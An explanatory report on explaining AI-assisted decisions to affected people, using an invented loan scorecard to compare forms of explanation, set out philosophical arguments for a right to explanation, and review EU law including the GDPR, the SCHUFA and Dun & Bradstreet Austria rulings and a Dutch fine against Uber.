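# Explaining AI decisions to the public: what the law requires, what can be done and what it costs

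## What does it mean to explain an AI decision to the public?

Explaining an AI decision means telling someone, in terms they can follow, what part a computer system played in the decision and why it came out as it did. Lenders use such systems to assess loan applications, hospitals to sort arriving patients by urgency, insurers to set premiums, and public bodies to help decide who receives a benefit. Data protection law in the European Union and the United Kingdom requires organisations to give people some information about these systems, and the EU also has a law specifically on AI, the AI Act. The duties apply mainly to significant decisions, meaning those with a legal or similarly serious effect on a person, such as refusing them credit or a benefit.

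There is no agreed list of technologies that count as AI. Belton, Bogiatzis-Gibbons and colleagues (2025), in *Credit where credit is due*, a research note for the UK's Financial Conduct Authority, suggest that the term could cover credit scoring as well as ChatGPT and facial recognition. The legal duties do not always depend on whether a system counts as AI. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, says in *What is ADM?*, its draft guidance on automated decision-making (updated March 2026), that a decision can fall under the rules even if it involves no AI or complex algorithm. Decisions made with a points system that a clerk could work out on paper may therefore be covered.

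*Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements* (Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul, 2026) treats an explanation as an answer to a question, stated or implied, that helps someone understand the subject. According to *Human-Centered Explainable AI (XAI)* (2021), people's questions include how the system works overall, why the outcome was not a different one, how to get a different one, and how well the system performs. A good answer to one of these can be useless for another. For example, an accuracy figure does not help a borrower who wants to know what to change to get a different decision.

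### From facts to a score, and from a score to a decision

A model is a rule that turns facts about a case, called inputs or features, into an output. Engineers once wrote such rules by hand, after asking specialists how they reached their conclusions. Most models now come from machine learning, in which a computer program works through many past cases with known outcomes and adjusts the rule until it reproduces those outcomes well. For a lender, the past cases are earlier borrowers, the inputs are facts such as income, and the outcome is whether each borrower repaid. The lender then applies the rule to new applicants.

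A score is a numerical output. Citizens Advice's *How lenders decide whether to give you credit* describes how scoring usually works in British lending. The lender gives points for each fact about the applicant, adds them up, and compares the total with a threshold it has set. Applicants below the threshold may be refused credit or charged more. Lenders use different systems, so one may accept an applicant whom another has refused.

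The following lender and applicant, who recur in later sections, are invented. The lender calculates:

score = 300 + 4 × income in thousands of pounds − 40 × missed payments in the last year + 10 × years at the current address

The lender gives a loan to anyone who scores 400 or more. The applicant earns £30,000, has missed two payments in the last year and has lived at her address for three years.

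| Item | Her figure | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Starting points | – | 300 |
| Income | £30,000 | +120 |
| Missed payments in the last year | 2 | −80 |
| Years at current address | 3 | +30 |
| **Total** | | **370** |

She is 30 points short, and the lender refuses her.

A score of 370 ranks her against other applicants as a credit risk. She was refused only because somebody at the lender chose 400 as the threshold. With a threshold of 360, she would have got the loan. An explanation of the refusal that covers the points but not the threshold therefore leaves out a human choice. Lenders may also apply rules that have nothing to do with points. Intelligent Finance's *Credit scoring*, a British lender's page for customers, gives two possible grounds for refusal: a score below the "cut-off", or a lending policy that rules the application out.

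The explanation also depends on who makes the final decision. If software compares the score of 370 with the cutoff of 400 and sends the refusal letter, the decision is solely automated, meaning that it involves no meaningful human involvement. If a loan officer weighs the score alongside other information and then decides, the ICO's *Definitions* describes this as having a "human in the loop", and the explanation has to cover the officer's reasoning as well as the score. EU and UK law each have their own test of when human involvement is meaningful.

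### Transparency and explainability

Transparency means disclosing that an AI system is in use, what it is for, what data it uses and how it performs. Explainability is the degree to which someone can give the reasons for a system's output in terms the audience understands. An organisation can have either without the other. A bank might disclose that it uses machine learning and publish its error rates, yet be unable to say why one customer scored badly. The invented lender's scorecard is simple enough to explain, but the lender could keep it secret.

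Official documents use "transparency" and "explainability" inconsistently. The UK government defined them separately in its 2023 white paper on AI regulation. Its *Data and AI Ethics Framework*, updated in December 2025 for public servants, makes explainability a part of transparency. The EU's High-Level Expert Group on AI did the same in 2019. In its scheme, as *Two Means to an End Goal* (2025) describes it, transparency also includes keeping records of how outputs came about and making sure people know whether they are dealing with a machine. In *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), the US standards body NIST uses transparency for "what happened" in a system, explainability for "how" it reached a decision, and interpretability for "why". Anyone reading a law or policy that requires "transparency" has to check whether that includes a duty to give reasons.

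System-level information describes how a system works in general and is the same for everyone, whereas a decision-specific explanation describes why one person received one outcome. Governments publish some system-level information in algorithm registers, which are public lists of the algorithmic systems an organisation or government uses, with a description of each. The ICO's *What goes into an explanation?* uses the similar-looking terms "process-based" and "outcome-based" explanations, but by process the ICO means governance, which covers who was responsible for the system, how they vetted the data and what they did to prevent bias. A lender could supply all of that without revealing how its scoring works.

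### What the applicant would learn

Suppose first that the lender sends her only a notice that an automated system helped to assess her application. This is useful because people often don't know that such systems are involved, and they cannot ask about a system they don't know exists. In a survey of 3,513 UK residents by the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, 93% had heard of driverless cars, but only 18% knew of the use of AI in welfare benefits (Say, 2025). But after reading the notice, the applicant still doesn't know what counted against her and has nothing to check.

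A general description tells her more. The lender might write that it considers income, recent payment record and time at the current address, and that a higher score makes acceptance more likely. She can now guess that the missed payments counted against her, but she can't tell how much, how close she came to being accepted, or whether the lender had her facts right. Real lenders' public guides tend to give about this much detail. Lloyds Bank's *Credit scoring*, a customer guide dated February 2026, names three sources of information: the application, the credit reference agencies (companies that hold records of people's borrowing) and the customer's existing accounts with the group. It then states, "We cannot be specific about how we calculate your score". Intelligent Finance says it withholds such details because people could use them to make fraudulent applications.

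With the formula and the threshold, she can calculate her score herself. She gets 370, sees that she is 30 points short, and can try other figures. This is still system-level information, the same for every applicant, but the model is simple enough that anyone comfortable with arithmetic can use it to explain their own result. *TED* (2018), a paper on teaching AI systems to produce explanations, notes that an equation may suit a statistician, but loan applicants need reasons without complex formulas or industry terms. The formula also doesn't show which facts the lender entered. If she missed one payment and the lender's records show two, she will calculate a score of 410 and the refusal will make no sense to her. She may suspect an error, but she cannot see where it is.

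The lender might write to her, "You scored 370 and needed 400. Our records show two missed payments in the last year, which took 80 points off your score. With one missed payment, you would have scored 410." If the record is wrong, she can dispute it and ask the lender to think again. Challenging a decision and having it reconsidered is called contestation. If the record is right, she can wait until one of the missed payments is more than a year old. Steps a person can take to get a different outcome in future are called recourse. The ICO gives the same two purposes, challenging a decision and changing one's behaviour, for telling people the reasons behind it. The letter combines two common forms of explanation. The 80 points are a feature attribution, which shows how much each input contributed to the outcome. The 410 is a counterfactual explanation, which describes what would have had to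 differ for the outcome to change.

She needs the letter to understand why she has no loan, but it wouldn't show her that the scorecard gives a tenant who has just moved 100 points fewer than a neighbour who has lived there for ten years, or that one missed payment cancels out £10,000 of income. Anyone who wants to know whether the scorecard is fair needs the weights and the results for many applicants.

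### Interpretable models and opaque ones

The scorecard is an interpretable model, which means it is simple enough for a person to follow how it turns inputs into an output. The lender can read the exact reasons for a decision from its formula. An opaque model is one whose workings are secret or too complex to follow directly. A scorecard that the lender keeps secret is opaque to applicants, but disclosing it would fix that. Disclosure would help very little with a model that combines hundreds of inputs through thousands of small rules, because even the lender's own staff cannot follow it.

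Complexity also affects the form an explanation can take. In the scorecard, a missed payment always lowers the score by 40 points. In a complex model, it might lower the score a lot for someone on a low income, hardly at all for someone with a long record at one address, and by some other amount for someone with both. "Your missed payments lowered your score by 80 points" then has no exact equivalent. In such cases, organisations apply a second technique after the decision, such as fitting a simple rule that imitates the complex model for applicants similar to the one asking. The applicant receives reasons drawn from this rule, which may differ from the real ones. The degree to which an explanation matches what the system actually did is called faithfulness.

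Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) that explaining opaque models afterwards is likely to perpetuate bad practice, and that designers should build interpretable models from the start when the stakes are high. The usual reply is that interpretable models predict less well. The UK government warns that explainability may require giving up some performance, but how often it does is an empirical question.

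### Who is asking

Several groups have a claim to an explanation of an AI decision, including the people it affects. *Meaningful XAI Based on User-Centric Design Methodology* (2023) identifies four audiences from legal requirements: the data scientists who build a system, the person operating it, the people its decisions affect, and the regulator, judge or auditor who examines it later. *Path To Gain Functional Transparency In Artificial Intelligence With Meaningful Explainability* (2023) also includes the general public, which that list omits, on the ground that the public mostly asks how a system works in general.

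An applicant who is refused a loan wants a short letter about her own case. The public, including people who will never apply, wants to know whether a lender should be using such a system, what it is meant to achieve, what data it uses, how often it is wrong and for whom. *Information That Matters* (2024), a study of what people without AI expertise need to know about algorithmic decisions, highlights information about the intention behind a system.

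The loan officer has to decide how much weight to give the score of 370 and then justify the result, so she needs to know what the score leaves out and when it tends to be misleading. *Trade-offs in Financial AI* (2026) notes that such staff typically don't need a model's full internal mechanics, but something they can use to write a file note or answer a regulator's question. The regulator has to judge whether thousands of decisions were lawful. It wants test results, records and technical documents, and it employs people who can read them.

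One text cannot serve the applicant, the public and the regulator. The applicant's letter contains her missed payments, which the public should not see. The regulator's file may contain scoring details that the lender withholds from everyone else for fear of fraud. Length is a lesser problem, but the applicant would also struggle to find the one line she needs, about two missed payments, in a document detailed enough to satisfy an auditor.

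The AI Act reflects this division. According to Sovrano and colleagues, it requires high-risk systems such as credit scoring to have detailed technical documentation, separate instructions for the deployer, and an explanation for the affected person. The deployer is the organisation that uses an AI system under its own authority. The invented lender is both the deployer and the controller, which is data protection law's term for the organisation that decides why and how personal data are used.

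Separate texts for different audiences can come to contradict each other. A lender might tell its customers that payment record matters most while its technical file shows that address matters most. *Understanding-First AI Engineering* (2026) proposes writing different versions for engineers, decision-makers and community members, but basing them all on the same evidence and keeping the assumptions and disagreements in that evidence visible.

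### When a language model decides

A language model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Suppose the lender gave one the applicant's file and asked for a yes or a no. The input would be the entire wording of the file and of the lender's instructions, so a change of phrasing could alter the answer. The calculation would run through billions of numbers, none of them labelled "missed payments", and there would be no points to add up and perhaps no threshold. The UK government tells public servants that fully explaining the logic of such a model's output can be impossible, and that SHAP and LIME, two standard techniques for explaining simpler kinds of model, may not work on it.

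Unlike a scorecard, however, a language model can produce a reason on request. If asked why it refused the loan, it might reply that the applicant had missed two payments. That reply is more generated text, and the applicant cannot tell by reading it whether it matches what produced the refusal. With the scorecard, the 80 points she lost are part of the sum that produced the refusal, and anyone with the formula and her file can check them.

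## Why should people be given an explanation?

Even if the hypothetical lender's scorecard is lawful and well tested, there are four main arguments for telling a refused applicant the reasons for its decision. She needs to know them in order to contest the decision, she needs them to get a different one next time, the lender owes them to her as a matter of respect, and institutions with power over people have to show that they use it properly. These arguments support different duties, and one is much stronger for a benefits office than for a private lender.

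### Contesting a decision, or getting a different one

The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh (2022), in *The Right to Explanation*, bases such a right on "informed self-advocacy", people's ability to put their interests to those who decide about them and to plan around the rules. The argument has four steps:

1. Informed self-advocacy matters a great deal to people under institutions they cannot realistically avoid, either because those institutions can coerce them or because they control something people need, such as credit.
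2. Opaque decisions threaten it, since people who don't know the rules can neither follow them nor notice when someone has misapplied them.
3. Explanations protect it better than the alternatives do.
4. The cost of providing explanations is tolerable.

In 2009, Washington, D.C. introduced a model called IMPACT to rate its schoolteachers and help decide whom to dismiss. The model was complex and its developer kept it secret. Dismissed teachers could not find anyone to tell them why they had lost their jobs.

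One objection to the third step is that people need only evidence of wrongdoing, not an explanation. Vredenburgh discusses Kyle Behm, an American who applied for a series of service jobs in 2012 and 2013, took personality tests as part of the applications, and was rejected by every employer. He never received an explanation, but a friend told him he had scored "red", the lowest score, and his father, a retired lawyer, used that to file a discrimination complaint. But most applicants have no lawyer in the family, and a non-expert who learns which fact counted against her often can't tell whether it should have, so she also needs to know the rule and the reasons for it. The EU's Court of Justice has also linked explanation to the ability to challenge a decision.

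In *No right to an explanation*, Karlan and Kugelberg (2025) argue that in most cases an explanation is unnecessary, impossible to obtain or not the best way to get what people want from it. They accept that sometimes only an explanation would expose an unjustified decision, but they think such cases are too rare and scattered to support a right. In *Explanation and The Right to Explanation*, Taylor (2023) recommends judging automated systems by their outcomes, because the reasons people want may be impossible to extract.

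But even if an audit of 10,000 refusals finds a low error rate, one applicant may still have been refused because the lender recorded a missed payment by mistake. She is the person most likely to notice the error, and to do so she needs to see the facts on file but may not need the lender's formula. How strongly this counts against Karlan and Kugelberg depends on how common such errors are and whether people who receive reasons contest decisions successfully. As Vredenburgh acknowledges, a right to reasons is of little use without an appeals process.

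The other difficulty is cost. Tailoring an explanation to each person takes staff and time, but a cheaper, general one may be too vague to use. Vredenburgh answers that decision-makers owe people only the main rules and the reasons for them, and that experts should help people apply these to their own cases free of charge, as welfare caseworkers do. When Indiana automated its welfare eligibility process, people received notices of "failure to cooperate" and no longer had a caseworker to ask which form or signature was missing.

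The answer also assumes that a simplified version of a complex model can supply the rules cheaply. This assumption is its weakest part, because the simplified version may not accurately reflect how the original works. For high-stakes decisions about harms or entitlements, Vredenburgh would rule out systems so opaque that people have no chance to learn how to comply with the rules.

An applicant who accepts the refusal may still want a different result next time. The lender could truthfully tell her that one fewer missed payment would have been enough, or £7,500 more income, or three more years at her address. If it mentions only income, she may take a second job when she could have waited for a missed payment to become more than a year old. In *Beyond Transparency*, Pamuk objects to counterfactual explanations from governments because whoever selects the advice gains power over the person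 who follows it. Pamuk imagines a child protection system that tells parents to move home or get mental health treatment if they want to keep their child. They would have little choice but to obey, even if the advice made no sense to them. The objection is much weaker if the organisation discloses all the realistic options, which is easy with a scorecard and hard with a complex model.

Vredenburgh prefers advice that combines the lender's rules with general findings about what leads people to repay loans. This gives applicants a reason to improve their finances and not just their scores. Staying in an unsuitable flat to gain ten points a year, for example, raises an applicant's score without making them a better borrower.

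### Respect

An organisation may owe reasons even to someone who has no grounds to challenge a decision and no prospect of a different result. Sarid and Ben-Zvi, in *Machine Learning and the Re-Enchantment of the Administrative State*, argue that giving people adequate reasons is a significant part of respecting their agency. One way to argue this is that people can understand and judge reasons. An organisation that makes a significant decision about someone and withholds its reasons ignores that ability and treats her as a case to process, which wrongs her even if the decision is correct.

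It is unclear how much explanation this argument requires. Employers often turn down applicants without giving reasons, and few people think every such applicant has been wronged. One honest sentence might show as much respect as a detailed report. The argument does rule out false reasons, however plausible or comforting. Sarid and Ben-Zvi also worry that if public agencies rely on predictions nobody can explain, the part of public life that humans can explain will gradually shrink.

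*Why a Right to an Explanation of Algorithmic Decision-Making Should Exist* (Kim and Routledge, 2021) bases a right to explanations from businesses on trust. Pamuk doubts that disclosing information justifies trust when the audience cannot evaluate it.

### Power that has to answer to the public

Strandburg (2019), in *Rulemaking and Inscrutable Automated Decision Tools*, observed that the debate had focused mainly on explanations for the people subject to decisions. According to the philosopher Seth Lazar, Vredenburgh and the legal scholar Margot Kaminski hold that decision-makers owe explanations chiefly to these people. Lazar argues in *Legitimacy, Authority, and the Political Value of Explanations* that the duty is primarily to the political community.

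The argument starts from the claim that people have power over others if they use AI systems to shape those people's prospects and those people can't do the same in return. Such power is generally acceptable only if its holders have the authority to use it and follow proper procedures. Members of the community must be able to find out whether both conditions are met. If the system is opaque, they can't find out unless the people in charge can explain how it reaches its decisions.

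To show why authority has to be public, Lazar imagines a town that appoints 1,000 litter constables by a secret random draw and keeps no record of it. A constable who orders a passer-by to pick up litter cannot prove the appointment. Lazar concludes that the town has failed to give the constables any authority.

Australia's Robodebt scheme was a use of public power that needed this kind of scrutiny. An automated system spread people's yearly income evenly across the year, then sent them debt notices for welfare overpayments. People with seasonal or irregular work therefore appeared to have earned money in periods when they had earned little or none. According to Vredenburgh, campaigners publicised how the system worked in general, which enabled people to correct mistakes without a detailed account of their own case.

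Lazar argues that organisations must be able to explain their decisions when asked, but don't have to explain every one. Elected representatives can examine a system in private where publication would help people to game it. The argument is weaker for private companies, although those that govern on the public's behalf, such as online platforms enforcing copyright law, must meet much the same standards as the state. An ordinary business must be able to show that it is authorised to act as it does, but the procedural standards may not apply to it. The invented lender is probably an ordinary business in this sense, so the case for requiring it to explain itself rests more on the applicant's own interests.

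Showing that a decision followed proper procedures may also not tell the public what it wants to know. During the Covid-19 pandemic, the UK government cancelled A-level exams and used an algorithm, though not a machine-learning one, to assign grades. Almost 40% of students received lower grades than they expected, and good students at large state schools had the biggest reductions. Pamuk argues that the algorithm met Lazar's criteria because the education secretary had authorised it, it followed rules, and it did not discriminate on legally protected grounds. The public still judged it unfair. People could make that judgement because the government had explained its aims, which included limiting grade inflation, and how its choices affected different schools. Pamuk calls this a system-level justification. Advice to one student on how to raise her predicted grade would not have explained those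 aims or effects.

### Why single out machines?

The philosopher Scott Robbins objects that a duty to explain may be wrongly attached to the system instead of the decision. A film recommender and a credit model might use the same technique, but only the credit model can stop someone from buying a home. If the duty comes from the effect on a person, the lender should give reasons for a refusal whether it came from a complex model, a points table or a loan officer. The arguments from contestation, recourse and respect all fit this view, and Vredenburgh holds that people have a right to explanations from human bureaucracies too. The argument from power gives a separate reason to examine systems, because one set of design choices can determine the outcome of thousands of cases.

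If human decisions call for reasons too, the standard for machines should arguably be no higher than the standard for people. *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (Zerilli et al., 2019) reviews evidence that people often mistake their own motives and invent reasons afterwards. A loan officer may sincerely say she rejected an applicant because of two missed payments when the real reason was a dislike she formed in the first few seconds. Nobody expects her to describe what happened in her brain, so Zerilli and colleagues think it wrong to expect an account of an AI system's inner workings. They support some form of right to explanation, but they want the standard to depend on the stakes and to require the sort of reasons that people give, such as which factors counted most. They would accept a stricter standard for AI if it became much more accurate and less discriminatory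 than people.

The public seems to demand more transparency from algorithms than from human decision-makers. Bonezzi and colleagues (2022) found this double standard in three experiments. They attribute it to a mistaken belief that we understand how other people decide, as Young (2022) reports for the British Psychological Society.

Lazar replies that an institution can explain a human decision without reading anyone's mind. It can show which procedure and evidence its staff used and whether they treated like cases alike, and it can do the same for an algorithm. There are also reasons to inspect a machine more closely than a person. If software misreads a date, a list of the main factors in the decision may not reveal the fault, and an engineer has to examine the software itself. This doesn't intrude on the software's privacy, as probing a person's thoughts would intrude on theirs. The lender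 can also rerun its scorecard with one missed payment instead of two, which it can't do with a loan officer's decision. The double-standard objection therefore counts against giving every applicant a technical account of the model, but it doesn't excuse the lender from giving reasons or letting a regulator inspect the system.

### When tested reliability may be enough

Another objection, which Lazar takes from the philosopher Alex John London, comes from medicine. A patient would choose a treatment that works better for unknown reasons over one that doctors can explain. If the same holds for AI, people should ask for proof of accuracy and worry less about explanations.

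Lazar answers that medicine has features that many other uses of AI lack. Researchers can test a treatment in randomised trials, patients often have good reason to trust their doctors, and both want the patient to get well. The invented lender learns whether the people it accepts repay, but not whether those it refused would have done so. Its interests also differ from the applicant's, since turning away a reliable borrower loses it some profit but might leave her without a home. Lazar adds that good results are not all that matters, since people have good reason to overthrow even a wise and benign dictator. London's point still holds for a well-tested tool that helps a trusted doctor to read a scan.

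### Explanation and justification

Suppose a lender writes, "Your missed payments lowered your score by 80 points." This correctly explains what lowered the score, but it doesn't show that a lender should count missed payments. If the scorecard took off 80 points for being over 55, the lender could explain that just as accurately. A justification gives reasons why the decision is right, for example that missed payments are a lawful and relevant ground for refusal.

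Górski (2026), in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law*, argues that a right to explanation should include justification, because technical details alone don't give consumers anything they can act on. Górski distinguishes the context of discovery, or how someone reaches a conclusion, from the context of justification, or the reasons that support it. Judges have to give legal reasons for a ruling, but they don't have to report their moods or passing thoughts. A court that relies on an expert also can't simply state that the expert has decided. Górski thinks a bank that relies on a credit score should likewise set out the facts, the legal and contractual rules that apply, and an argument that connects them.

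In the applicant's case, a full justification would state that the lender's records show two missed payments in the last year, that recent missed payments are evidence of difficulty repaying, that the law lets lenders consider them, and that they outweigh the points in her favour. She could dispute any of these claims. She could also ask why the lender gives ten points for each year at the same address, which may be harder to justify. Prajescu and Confalonieri (2025), in *Argumentation-Based Explainability for Legal AI*, also favour explanations built as arguments that people can challenge. In one structure they describe, each side has a rule in its favour and a third rule decides which prevails.

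A justification can be sound and still have nothing to do with how the decision was made. A lender could refuse someone because of her postcode and then send her a well-argued letter about missed payments. Górski suggests that language models could draft justifications, supported by logical rules because such models can present false information as fact. That would make persuasive letters easy to produce, whatever the real reason for a refusal. Lazar considers "mere justification" insufficient because it can show that a decision was permissible without showing how it was made.

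A causal account shows whether the stated reason actually affected the decision. Without the two missed payments, the applicant's score would have been 450 instead of 370, and she would have been accepted. She needs this account to know that the missed payments were the real reason for the refusal, as well as the justification to judge whether they were a good reason.

### Which explanation for which purpose

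| Purpose | What the explanation has to contain | In the loan example |
|---|---|---|
| Contesting a decision | The facts and the rule behind it, the grounds for the rule, and a causal account showing that these produced the result | The two missed payments on file, the 80 points they cost her, and why the lender may count them |
| Getting a different outcome | Every realistic change that would be enough | One fewer missed payment, £7,500 more income or three more years at her address |
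| Showing respect | The true main reason, in words the person can judge | "We refused you mainly because of two recent missed payments" |
| Holding an institution to account | System-level information about aims, rules, data and effects on different groups, with a justification of the choices | Why the threshold is 400, who set it and which groups it mostly excludes |
| Deciding whether to rely on a tool | Test results from realistic conditions | How well the score predicts repayment, and the lack of evidence about people the lender refused |

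## What does European Union law require?

EU law on explaining AI decisions comes mainly from two regulations, which apply directly in every member state. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018, governs the use of personal data and gives people rights over decisions made by a computer alone. The AI Act, passed in 2024, adds a right to an explanation that also covers decisions in which a human takes part. In February 2025 the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, ruled that the GDPR contains a right to an explanation, which scholars had disputed for years. The AI Act's right has formally applied since August 2026, but it probably gives nobody a usable claim yet.

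### What the GDPR's text provides

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a solely automated decision that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The Court of Justice treats this as a prohibition, so an organisation can break it even if nobody has objected. An organisation may take such a decision only if it is necessary for a contract with the person, a law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. Where it relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person have a human intervene, give their point of view and contest the decision, but Article 22 doesn't mention giving them an explanation.

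Under guidelines that the EU's data protection authorities adopted in 2018, human involvement counts only if it is more than a token gesture. The human must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data. If the invented lender's loan officer signs every refusal that the scorecard produces, the decision is still solely automated. The decision probably falls outside Article 22 if she weighs the score against other evidence and sometimes overrules it.

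Articles 13, 14 and 15 require the lender to give the applicant information. Article 13 applies when the lender collects data from the applicant, and Article 14 when it gets data from elsewhere, such as a credit reference agency. Article 15 lets her ask for information at any time, including after a refusal, and the lender normally has a month to reply. All three articles use the same words to require the controller to disclose that automated decision-making exists and give "meaningful information about the logic involved", along with the significance and likely consequences for the person. This duty applies "at least" to the decisions that Article 22 covers. Under Article 12, the information must be concise, easy to understand and in plain language.

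The explicit reference to an explanation is in recital 71, which says that the safeguards for automated decisions should include the right "to obtain an explanation of the decision reached". Recitals are the numbered paragraphs at the start of an EU law that set out its purposes. Courts use them to interpret the articles, but they don't create duties. The lawmakers included human intervention and the right to contest a decision in both recital 71 and Article 22, but they included explanation only in the recital.

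### The dispute over a right to explanation

Before the GDPR took effect, Bryce Goodman and Seth Flaxman argued that it would in practice create a right to explanation, which would let people ask why an algorithm had reached a particular decision about them. Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi replied in 2017 that the regulation contained no such right. They pointed out that recitals aren't binding, and that lawmakers had removed the right to an explanation from the binding text of an earlier draft. They also argued that the information required by Articles 13 and 14 can only describe how a system works in general, because an organisation has to provide it before making any decision. Article 15 uses the same words, so they argued that it should mean the same thing. On this reading, people have a right to general information about the system but not to an explanation of a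 specific decision.

Andrew Selbst and Julia Powles thought that this framed the question wrongly. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) summarises their view as being that the rights together required explanation in practice, whatever they were called. On this view, information is "meaningful" only if it is useful to the person who receives it, and she needs it to contest the decision. They also doubted that an account of the system could be separated from an account of the decision. The scorecard supports them, because the formula that describes the system also explains each applicant's score. The distinction matters much more for an opaque model, because an applicant could not reconstruct her own result from a general description of how the model works.

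Other scholars accepted that such a right might exist but doubted that it would achieve much. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) reports that many were sceptical because so many automated decisions fall outside the GDPR's rules. It adds that the modernised Convention 108, a Council of Europe data protection treaty, seems more generously worded. *Deep opacity and AI* (2025) describes the extent and enforceability of the GDPR right as disputed. The Court of Justice has now settled whether the right exists, but doubts about its scope remain.

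### When a credit score is itself a decision

One way to avoid Article 22 was for one company to calculate a score and another to make the decision. In Germany, a lender refused a loan to a person called OQ in court papers, after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA, the country's leading credit agency. When OQ asked SCHUFA for information, it disclosed the score and outlined its method of calculation, but kept the weights secret. It also argued that it made no decisions about anyone, because its customers decided whether to lend.

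In December 2023 the Court of Justice rejected that argument (case C-634/21). It held that producing a score by automated means is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on the score when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract with the person. Otherwise, the court reasoned, the person could be left without an explanation of the score. The agency knows how the score was produced but wouldn't have to explain it, because the lender made the decision, and the lender couldn't explain it.

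Under the ruling, a loan officer's involvement at the lender doesn't necessarily remove the applicant's rights, because the agency may already have made the automated decision. The court didn't define "strongly". The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led to a refusal in almost every case, and the result would be less certain if lenders overruled one low score in five. The judgment also concerned a score that one company passed to another, so it is less clear how far its reasoning extends to a lender, like the invented one, whose staff use the lender's own score. For such a lender, the usual question is whether the officer's involvement is meaningful.

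### The €10 phone contract

The case that settled the dispute began when an Austrian mobile phone operator refused to sign or extend a €10-a-month contract with a customer, CK. Dun & Bradstreet Austria (D&B), a credit assessment company, had run an automated check and found her not creditworthy enough.

CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered D&B to give her meaningful information about the logic involved. D&B went to court, arguing that it had a trade secret to protect and had already told her enough. It had told her that it gave "equal weighting" to certain socio-demographic data in calculating her score. In October 2019 Austria's Federal Administrative Court ruled that this was not enough. CK asked the City of Vienna to enforce the ruling, but the city refused, saying that D&B had met its obligation, even though the company had supplied nothing new. She then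 sued in Vienna's administrative court.

That court appointed an expert to work out what D&B had to disclose. The expert's list included CK's data, the mathematical formula, the value D&B had assigned to her for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. The expert also wanted D&B to list the scores it had produced under the same rule in the six months before and after CK's, so that CK could check what D&B told her. She had good reason to check, because the information D&B had sent her suggested that her credit standing was very good, but D&B had in fact profiled her as unable to afford €10 a month.

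The Vienna court asked the Court of Justice of the European Union how much the GDPR required. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), decided on 27 February, the Court of Justice held that Article 15 gives people "a genuine right to an explanation" (paragraph 57) of how the automated mechanism works and of the result it produced for them. It reasoned from the article's purpose. People who don't understand the reasons for a decision can't properly exercise their rights under Article 22 to give their view on it and contest it. The Court of Justice also relied on recital 71, which isn't binding itself but helped it interpret the binding text. The judgment is much closer to Selbst and Powles's reading than to that of Wachter and her colleagues.

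### What the explanation has to contain

The controller must explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data to reach the result, in a way that lets the person understand which of their data it used. Merely sending a complex formula or describing every step of the process in detail doesn't meet this duty, because neither is concise and intelligible enough (paragraph 59). A complicated model doesn't relieve the controller of the duty (paragraph 61), so an organisation that chooses an opaque model must still explain it.

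In paragraph 62 the court suggested that, in cases like CK's, a national court could find it sufficient to tell the person to what extent different data would have led to a different result. This is a counterfactual explanation, and organisations can compute one in several ways. A lender would probably comply by telling the applicant that she would have been accepted with one missed payment instead of two, as long as it also listed the other data it had used. Writing only "your credit score was too low" would not comply, because it doesn't tell her which data the lender used or how.

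The court left the national judge to decide whether a counterfactual is enough in a given case, and sometimes it shouldn't be. For example, a lender might tell an applicant only that £7,500 more income would have changed the result, when the model also used her postcode. The explanation could be true, but it leaves out the factor she would most want to dispute. The lender's duty to let her understand which of her data the model used should rule out such an explanation.

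The judgment neither requires organisations to disclose the formula in every case nor forbids them to. The court quoted the 2018 guidelines, under which a controller need "not necessarily" reveal the full algorithm. Much of the expert's list could still be useful to CK. She would learn more from her data and the value assigned to her for each factor than from the formula alone, provided that D&B presented them in a form she could follow.

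The word "actually" also makes faithfulness a legal requirement, since a plausible account of some other procedure would not comply. D&B therefore had to explain how it reached the result it used, not just the favourable one it had described to CK. The judgment is weaker on how she could confirm that an explanation is true. The Vienna court had warned that the right would be useless if controllers could supply false information. The Court of Justice answered that another part of Article 15 gives people access to their personal data, so they can check whether the data are correct. CK could use that access to obtain the credit profile that D&B had sent to the phone operator, but not to test D&B's account of what its system did with her data.

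The right also doesn't include the justification that Górski wants. It entitles a person to learn how the controller reached the result, but the court didn't require the controller to show that its criteria were good.

### Trade secrets

D&B had also relied on trade secrecy. EU law protects information as a trade secret if it is not generally known in the relevant trade, it has commercial value because it is secret, and its holder has taken reasonable steps to keep it secret. A scoring formula can easily meet those conditions. Austrian law went further and, as a rule, denied people access to information under Article 15 if this would compromise a business or trade secret.

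The Court of Justice ruled that the GDPR doesn't allow such a blanket exclusion. A company that considers some of the information a trade secret must give it to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the company's interest against the person's and decides how much she may see. The same procedure applies when the information includes other people's personal data, as the expert's list of scores might have. Under the recitals, access should not harm trade secrets, but this must not lead to "a refusal to provide all information".

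This takes the final decision about secrecy away from the company. It also lets an independent body compare the company's explanation with the real procedure, which partly makes up for the person being unable to do so herself. But she has to file a complaint or a lawsuit to get that far. CK's case began before October 2019 and concerned a contract worth €10 a month. After the judgment, the Vienna court still had to determine exactly what D&B had to give her.

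### The Uber fine

A regulator can also act for many people at once. In 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 for making unlawful automated decisions about its drivers and failing to inform them properly. According to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, Uber's system suspended drivers' accounts for suspected fraud or low customer reviews, and deactivated them permanently if the reviews stayed low. Drivers could not earn money through Uber while their accounts were inactive, so the effect on them was significant.

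The case began when the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a human rights organisation, took complaints from 171 French drivers to the French authority. The Dutch authority handled them because Uber has its European headquarters in the Netherlands. It found that Uber had breached both the prohibition in Article 22 and the duty to inform in Article 13. The incidents took place between 2018 and 2022. Uber has since stopped the practices and has appealed against the fine, but no court has given a final ruling.

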